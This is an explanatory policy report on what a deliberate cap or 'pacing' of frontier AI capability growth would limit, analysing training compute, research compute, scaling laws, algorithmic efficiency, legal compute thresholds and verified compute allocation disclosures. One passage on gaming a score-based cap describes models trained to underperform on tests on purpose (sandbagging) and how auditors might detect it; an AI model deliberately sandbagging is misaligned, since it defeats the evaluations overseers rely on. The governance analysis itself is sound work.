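# What a Deliberate Cap on AI Capability Growth Would Actually Limit

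## What does it mean to cap the growth of AI capability?

A cap on the growth of AI capability is a limit that a developer or a government deliberately sets on how capable AI systems may become or how fast they may improve. Capability means what a system can do, such as write software, prove a theorem, break into a computer network or carry out research. Proposals to slow AI down go back at least to 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on the largest training projects. Sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led the early campaign, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By the summer of 2026, co-founders and chief scientists of the leading AI companies also supported a slowdown.

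On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately choosing how fast frontier AI development proceeds. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

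It is much less clear what exactly would be paced. The signatories wrote of "frontier-wide progress" in one sentence and "automated AI development" in another, which may not be the same thing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement" and of limits on unchecked progress, without naming a unit for either. Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed speed limits on AI improving itself and pacing the frontier as separate principles for legislation. The blogger who introduced the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* thought the biggest question in the pacing debate was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. In the August discussion that thezvi collected in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one commentator who liked the idea of a speed limit had "no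 idea" how to measure it.

The policy writer Anton Leicht says of capping AI capability growth that "no one knows what that means" (Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*). Leicht expects this vagueness to lead opponents to attack proposals that nobody has made, supporters to promise benefits that no mechanism would deliver, and frightened politicians to choose a blunt measure, such as a ban on deploying new models. A road speed limit works because drivers and police can both measure speed. Capability has no such measure, so whoever writes a cap has to pick some other quantity to stand in for it.

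### How a frontier model comes about

The quantities a cap could limit belong to different stages of building a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and building it means finding good values for them.

To build AI models, companies fill data centres with specialised chips, gather text, code and images, and run many small experiments to learn which designs and data work best. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train one model. Research compute is broader and covers all the computing a company uses to make models more capable, including experiments and the company's own use of AI, but not the computing that serves customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example of what a company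 might disclose, in which capabilities research uses 64% of all computing and serving customers uses 19%. The experiments also increase algorithmic efficiency, meaning that better methods and data let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations.

The next stage is pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might follow. An automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters so that the fragment that actually followed gets a higher probability. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text kept out of the training data. The loss for a single fragment is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for one quarter, and zero for a probability of one. The pretraining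 loss is the average of these values, so a lower loss means better predictions.

A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Post-training is the training that follows, and most of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as a programming problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make successful outputs more likely. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, attributes most of the recent gains in mathematics and hacking to this stage and adds that companies achieved them on older computing clusters.

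The model's parameters are now fixed, but its capabilities can still change. With a web browser, a place to run code, or more inference compute (the computing a model uses while answering, for instance to reason at length or try a problem many times), the same model can complete tasks it would otherwise fail.

This makes testing harder than it sounds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and a capability index is a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks, such as the well-known Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Both record what a model did under the conditions of the test. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better instructions, better tools, more inference compute or a little extra training. Latent capability is what good elicitation would bring out but the available tests do not show.

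After testing, the company may release the model to customers. Whether or not it does, it can use the model to help build the next one. Hammond's list of the tasks that companies are close to automating covers nearly every stage above: pretraining and post-training, building the practice environments for reinforcement learning, generating data, running evaluations, and designing algorithms and low-level chip software. Because each model can help build the next, a limit at one stage can affect later models as well as the one under construction.

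### Inputs and outputs

Some of these quantities are inputs that a developer uses to make a model, and others are outputs that people measure once the model is made.

| Point in the chain | Quantity a cap could limit | Input or output | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and all training | Research compute | Input | Capabilities research takes at most 15% of a company's computing (Larsen and Dean) |
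| Training of one model | Training compute | Input | No model uses more than a set number of FLOP |
| End of pretraining | Pretraining loss | Output of one stage | No pretrained model has a loss below a set value |
| Testing | Benchmark scores or a capability index | Output | The best score rises by at most a set number of points a year |
| Testing with strong elicitation | What evaluators can draw out of the model | Output | The same ceiling applies to the best performance evaluators can obtain |
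| Building the next model | AI's part in AI research | Input to the next model | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help (AI Futures Project) |
| Any point | Time | Neither | A developer waits a set period before the next step |

The nine-month rule comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a week after the letter. The paper also lists targets that are not in the table, including the supply of chips, human researchers, and the incentive to do research, which a requirement to publish every result would weaken. Limits on time include delays to training runs and waiting periods for new models, which Amodei wants in law.

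Limits on inputs are appealing because a company knows how many chips it plans to use before it starts, and an auditor can count them. Leicht grants that such limits are easy to measure and agree on, but objects that they look fairly easy to game. A deeper difficulty is that as algorithms improve, each chip yields more capability, whether it escapes the limit or is allowed under it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than access to compute (Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*).

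Outputs are closer than inputs to what people worry about, but they appear only after the model exists. Pretraining loss is hard to classify as either an input or an output, because it is a result of pretraining but no customer or attacker uses it. It became the subject of a public exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

A regulator can also combine limits on inputs with measurements of capability. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety research, which would limit the share left for making models more capable. The regulator would then measure capability to see whether the limit is working and adjust the shares. Because the legal rule would apply to computing, noisy capability measurements would do less damage than if a single test score decided whether a company had broken the law.

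### Levels and rates

A level cap sets a maximum for capability. If C is capability on some scale, the rule is C ≤ K for a fixed K. A rate cap limits how much capability may grow over a period, so that C next year minus C this year must not exceed some r. Developers under a level cap can advance at any speed until they reach K and then must stop, while a rate cap constrains them from the first day but never stops them. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a voluntary rate cap in which a company works out how fast it could safely advance its overall capabilities and commits to going no faster, unless that would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

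A level cap needs only a scale that ranks models in the right order. A rate cap also needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability, because otherwise the choice of measure can decide who breaks the law. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 100 questions. In one year, company P's score rises from 50 correct answers to 62, and company Q's from 88 to 97. If the law allows a gain of ten points a year, P has broken it and Q has not. If the law instead forbids companies to cut their errors by more than half in a year, P is within the law because its errors fell from 50 to 38, but Q has broken it because its errors fell from 12 to 3.

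Either way of counting can be reasonable, depending on the work. If a job needs twenty correct answers in a row, and errors are independent, Q's model has gone from finishing about 8% of such jobs to about 54%, while P's model still finishes almost none. Q made by far the larger advance for that kind of work, and the rule in points allowed it. If single answers are what matter, the rule in points is fairer. A level cap at 90 correct answers avoids the problem because it is the same rule as a minimum of ten errors, so Q breaks it whether we count correct answers or errors.

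One way around this is to schedule rising ceilings, with one for this year and a higher one for next year. The AI Futures Project considers a similar approach for models that do AI research, with a capability ceiling that might rise over time, because a permanently fixed ceiling would be feasible for one country acting alone only if it were fairly high. The steps need not be equal. The regulator can set each ceiling according to what models at that level can do, although this means judging models before anyone has built them.

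### Pacing and capability restraint

The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into being within a given jurisdiction. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), a later piece from the same group, defines it more briefly as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level. If T(c) is the date on which someone first builds an AI of capability c, pacing means making T(c) later for the values of c that matter.

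This definition is useful because it measures an intervention's effect in time rather than in units of capability. A six-month delay is the same length at any level of capability, so the scale for c only has to rank models. The drawback is that calculating the delay requires knowing when developers would have reached c without the intervention, which nobody observes. Larsen and Dean, for example, estimate that capping the share of computing used for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway in which AI rapidly builds better AI) by a year. That figure is rough and depends on how fast they expect AI to improve without a cap.

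The length of the delay also depends on the level of capability. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, holding research compute to a constant share of the total adds most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability, where the Project thinks the time is least valuable. The nine-month rule allows faster progress than that at low levels and slower progress at high ones. Two policies can therefore delay a distant milestone by a year each but give society that extra time at quite different levels of capability.

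Under this definition, two people can both favour pacing and still disagree about whether AI progress should speed up. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate". That counts as pacing if automated research would otherwise make progress explosive, because each level of capability would arrive later than it would have. A cap that held growth to the 2026 rate would be far stricter than the slowdown Ball describes.

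Carlsmith uses a broader term, capability restraint, for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Safe development also depends on safety progress, which is learning to build more capable systems safely, and risk evaluation, which is knowing how dangerous the next step would be. A single company can exercise restraint by using its lead over competitors to do safety work, or by dropping out of the race. Carlsmith calls this individual restraint, as opposed to collective restraint, in which several companies or countries slow down together. Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. A cap could be used for either, but green-lighting is more demanding because someone has to decide how large the next step is before allowing it.

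### Four tests for a candidate quantity

Because competition pushes the debate towards collective limits, rivals will not accept a company's own word about the capped quantity, so an outsider must be able to measure it. For computing, Lifland says auditors must confirm that the machines they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no hidden machines. For a test score, the outsider needs access to the company's unreleased models.

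It also matters whether developers can know the capped quantity before they train the model. A developer can plan a training run to stay under a FLOP limit, but it can only forecast the finished model's score, so it may exceed a limit on scores in good faith. By then the model exists, the company can use it internally or a thief can copy it, and a rule can only restrict its use.

Companies could also game a cap, and how they did so would depend on the quantity it limited. A company under a limit on research compute could have an outside firm generate training data and send it back, so the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy such data. A company under a limit on test scores could train its models to do badly on purpose, which is a form of sandbagging, the general term for a model performing below its ability on a test. The group thinks evaluators could probably catch this by giving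 the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of it. That judgement assumes the auditors have deep access, which they would not have by default.

The last test is how much latent capability the capped quantity leaves out. Suppose a company keeps its measured score flat for a year while its models get better at using tools and long reasoning, which the evaluation does not allow. The company has stayed within the cap, but its models have become more capable, and this will show as soon as someone runs them in a setup that allows both. The cap would miss this growth even if an auditor measured the score perfectly and nobody cheated.

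## What would a limit on training compute hold down?

Training compute is the one candidate for a cap that legislators have already written into law. It is simple to calculate, and adding more of it has been the most dependable way to make a model better. But models also improve because methods and data improve, and a limit on compute would not restrict those gains. How much capabilities would still grow under the limit depends on how fast compute and algorithmic efficiency are each growing, and researchers know the first rate far better than the second.

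### Counting the operations

A language model processes text in fragments called tokens. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in the model. In training, it also works out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations.

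Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this shortcut with a detailed count for six models and found differences of at most about 10%. Their best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers choose N and D before training, so they know C in advance, and an outsider can estimate it from the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. An auditor who multiplies the weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gets an upper bound on the training compute without seeing the model, its data or its code.

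Large training runs are also hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could trace through sales records and electricity use. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Running at full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same 16 chips a thousand years.

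It is less clear which operations should count. The EU AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, but they were writing in 2024, before reinforcement learning contributed as much as it does now. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2023 proposal for closing off superintelligence, also covers distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one). It would add the large model's compute to the small model's total, and it treats fine-tuning the same way. Chips can also work with shorter, less precise numbers, and MIRI's draft counts operations so that switching to them does not shrink the total.

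Heim and Koessler think such details are not critical while training compute is growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable when crossing the threshold means more paperwork. Under a prohibition, developers would plan their training runs to end just below the threshold, so a definition that changed the count by a factor of two would change which models they could build.

### What ten times more compute buys

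The best-known link between compute and performance is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, N, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text, D. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents a and b.

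Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

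| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Fall in loss from ten times Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.072 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.053 |

The last column is calculated from the corrected fit, in which Chinchilla's size penalty is 0.081 and its data penalty 0.075, for a total loss of 1.974. The best way to spend ten times as much compute is to increase parameters and tokens about equally, so each grows by a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten. The size penalty then falls to 0.055, the data penalty to 0.049, and the loss to 1.921. A further tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.035.

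A fall of 0.053 in loss raises the probability the model typically assigns to the right next token only slightly, from 13.9% to 14.6%. These improvements multiply across tokens, so the larger model assigns the actual text of a 100-token passage a probability nearly 200 times higher.

Compute also predicts benchmark scores, which people care about more directly. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They found that −log Q falls as a power of training compute, where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing. They fitted this rule to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of about two percentage points.

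A developer that can't add training compute gives up a fairly predictable amount of performance if its methods and data stay fixed, but no developer keeps them fixed.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose developers needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to reach a level of performance that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has then grown ninefold, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 terms.

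Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated by adding logarithms. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Training compute accounts for log 4 / log 12, or 56%, of that growth, and efficiency for the other 44%. A freeze on training compute would remove the 56% and leave effective compute growing threefold a year.

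The same calculation can be expressed as a delay, which is how the AI Futures Project defines pacing. Effective compute takes 2.8 years to rise by a factor of 1,000 if it grows twelvefold a year, and 6.3 years if it grows threefold a year, a delay of 3.5 years.

Compute is currently growing somewhat faster than in this example. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of five each year. If efficiency still triples each year, a freeze on compute would remove 59% of the combined growth and leave 41%.

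The fivefold figure combines longer training runs, cheaper computing and higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. That leaves growth of about 3.6 times a year from more and better chips. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, which is another 1.4 times a year. The remaining factor of about 2.6 is roughly the growth in companies' spending on hardware.

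The benefit of a cap should be measured against how fast training compute would grow without one, and that growth may slow anyway. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, so frontier runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year without taking an ever larger share of the world's chips. If training compute would have slowed to 2.5 times a year without a cap, a freeze removes only 45% of the growth.

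### How fast does efficiency improve?

The estimate of three times a year is much less certain than the figure for compute, because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to the way economists estimate productivity. Researchers take the improvement in AI performance, subtract the part that a scaling law attributes to extra compute, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Any error in the scaling law therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

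For some years the standard estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Their main model assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. They also tested the alternative, that better methods change the exponents of the scaling law, and saw little sign of it in the data.

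Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

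Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, began to replace the older design, the LSTM, in 2017. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Chinchilla popularized a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data, and the gain from that change also grows with scale.

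Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. The Transformer and the new division of compute accounted for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. The extrapolation is very long, since their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap. The basic finding is still a problem for the simple sum above, which treats compute and efficiency as independent.

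One of their examples shows why. A developer trains a bigger model every year with the same recipe, which includes mixture of experts, a technique in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The developer's efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The apparent progress comes entirely from larger runs of a method the developer already had. Freezing compute would stop that progress, but an analyst who used the LSTM as a reference would have counted it as efficiency progress and expected it to continue.

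A rule based on effective compute would therefore have to name the reference method as well as the date. A freeze on plain training compute may also hold down more than the sum suggests. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may not recognise a method that helps only at large scale if they cannot run it at that scale.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han used a different method and reached a different conclusion about where the gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better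 data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted, so multiplying them is a fair approximation and gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their main total because the published estimates, of at most threefold, were so uncertain. If Patel and Han are right, that omission was large.

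But 10¹⁹ FLOP is 50 million times less than Grok 4's training run, and Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to large models. Small models have limited capacity and benefit greatly from carefully selected text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han also think that work on models mattered more than their result suggests. Much of it went into making very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory, which doesn't show up as a reduction in compute in a small run.

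The effect of a freeze varies considerably across these estimates. If compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, freezing it leaves 41% of the growth when efficiency improves threefold a year, 32% when it improves 2.1-fold, and 28% when it improves 1.9-fold. These figures cover only pretraining, and reinforcement learning and inference compute would add further gains.

### Thresholds that trigger duties and ceilings that prohibit

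The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Heim and Koessler stress that a developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

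California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it requires reports of critical safety incidents. Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use.

MIRI's draft agreement would instead prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example with a much higher training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on running a model.

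| Rule or proposal | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, any training | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run |
| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| MIRI draft, any training | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties to notify, evaluate, report and secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Duties to publish and report |
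| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibited |

MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU's threshold for extra scrutiny and about 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal to train. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure because, they argue, nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would be twice Grok 4's compute, and at fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute doubles in about five months.

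The MIRI draft cites as precedent the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a FLOP count, unlike a bomb's yield, is not close to what the other side fears. Scher and colleagues accept this and would rather limit what trained models can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training.

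### Compute as a filter and as a ceiling

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. When the EU's rule and a similar American executive order were new, she called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She mainly objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

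These examples compare parameters, which are only one factor in 6ND. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, but used about the same training compute because it trained on more than four times as much text. Comparing sizes therefore makes the small models seem to have needed less compute than they did. Hooker's broader point still holds, though, since Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher with about the same compute.

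Hooker also objects that a count of training FLOP leaves out improvements developers make to a model after training, and that a threshold encourages developers to evade it. For example, the American order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total.

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should be a first filter that picks out the few models worth a closer look, and tests of those models should then determine which safety measures they need. To filter this way, a regulator needs a measure that is easy to check and available before training, and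 risk estimates and capability tests meet neither requirement.

I find no good answer to this in Hooker's essay as far as filters go.

When a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, after which the regulator can let the model go. Hooker's own alternatives, a threshold that moves with each year's models and an index of several measures, would still be filters, though more refined ones.

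A compute cap differs from a compute filter because no test follows it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead, and that those decisions should rest on measures of capability and risk. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would use compute in the way the paper advises against. The case for compute as a filter therefore does not support using it as a cap, and defenders of the filter do not claim that it does.

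A cap on training compute would slow growth if it left each developer with a weaker model than it would otherwise have built, and the scaling laws suggest that it would. This can be true even though compute ranks different developers' models poorly, as Hooker's comparisons show. The more serious problem for a cap is her other point, that the relationship between compute and capability changes over time.

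With efficiency improving threefold a year, a ceiling meant to hold capability constant has to fall by two thirds every year. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, it would reach 10²² in about four years, which is a week's work for the 16 chips that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. This would take longer if efficiency improves more slowly in small runs, as Gundlach and colleagues believe. Heim and Koessler note that lowering a threshold to keep up with better algorithms regulates more and more start-ups and academics, while leaving it in place lets capability rise beneath it. Scher and colleagues would give their technical body the power to lower the ceiling, but their draft also bans research into better training algorithms, which is far harder to detect than a building full of chips.

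## What would a limit on research compute hold down?

The small experiments that lead to better training methods also run on chips. Each may be far below any legal threshold, so a ceiling on single runs misses them. A cap on research compute counts them together with the final training run, so it limits both factors of effective compute. A company has fewer operations for training its next model, and it can run fewer of the experiments that would make each operation more productive.

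Lifland thinks pacing works much better when it slows these experiments too. If a regulator only delays training runs, a company's researchers keep finding better methods. The company can use those methods all at once when the regulator approves its next run, and a rival country can steal them before then.

The cap would apply to a share of the company's computing, such as 10% in an example from Lifland or 15% from Larsen and Dean. The company would keep its chips and could earn money by using them to serve customers, so the cap would cost it less than a halt. But a company that dropped the cap could move those chips back to research and produce a spike in progress, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026).

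### From workload logs to a published share

An outsider can't tell by looking at a data centre what it is being used for, so Larsen and Dean begin with what they call verified compute allocation disclosures, in which companies regularly publish how they divide their computing and an auditor checks the figures.

The company first logs every job its chips run, recording the type of chip, the time window and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). For a research job, it also records the owner, the code and the datasets. It records any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs or agents that the job started, because one agent can set off a long chain of experiments. For customer work, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of it is later used for training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer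 not to retain data.

Next, the company converts all its chips to one unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents. Suppose it does research on 100 new chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and serves customers with 400 H100s. Research then takes 20% of the GPU-hours but 38% of the computing (250 out of 650). The ratio of 2.5 is a judgement, since a new chip may be far better than an old one at training but only a little better at answering questions. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the ratios they use.

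AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Capabilities work includes running experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI within the company for any of these. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines, broken machines and new racks that aren't yet in use.

Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the result perhaps every two weeks. Besides the split, the company would report its method, its likely error, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as something other than capabilities work, so that outsiders could judge the labels. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. The disclosure would at first be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Larsen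 and Dean would later move it to financial filings or a dedicated regulation, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

The second half of the proposal moves computing out of capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with two invented disclosures:

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
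| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Another 2% in the first disclosure is marked as customer computing whose results the company trains on, which brings the capabilities total to 66%. Most of the computing moved out of research goes to customers, and much less goes to safety research.

The 64% starting point is plausible for at least one company. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and by the filing's estimate less than a third went to serving customers. These figures can't confirm the 64% because they are in dollars and don't separate capabilities research from safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development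 inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation as one of three measures of pace, and the company plans to have outside evaluators check such figures.

### How much slower would research go?

Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. Progress would slow by less than that, because a company would drop its least promising experiments first. A convenient approximation is that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute. The square root of 4.3 is about 2.1, so progress would run at about 48% of its former rate.

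Two recent models put the exponent close to one half. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival may do research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies an exponent of log 1.9 / log 3.5, or 0.51. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the formula

rate of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

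and credits it to Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With an exponent of 0.45, the cap leaves 52% of the former rate. But nobody has watched a leading AI company lose three quarters of its research compute, and both models are simplifications. An exponent of 0.3 would leave 65% of the rate, and one of 0.7 would leave 36%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli's main argument is that this estimate is too high, because when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. Allowing for that brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, so limits on research compute would be more effective than if METR's estimate were right.

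Under the formula, a company could also make up for the cut and restore its old rate of progress by multiplying its research labour by 4.3^(0.45/0.55), or about 3.3. Hiring that many people would be slow, and AI workers would need chips from the capped share. But better models, and more efficient ways of running them, get more work out of the same chips. The AI Futures Project concedes that human researchers would go on finding such savings even if a company had to use all its computing to serve customers. The formula may overstate how easily labour can replace computing, though. As Tadepalli says, researchers without computing can't find out which of their ideas work, and at some point more ideas are no use without more tests.

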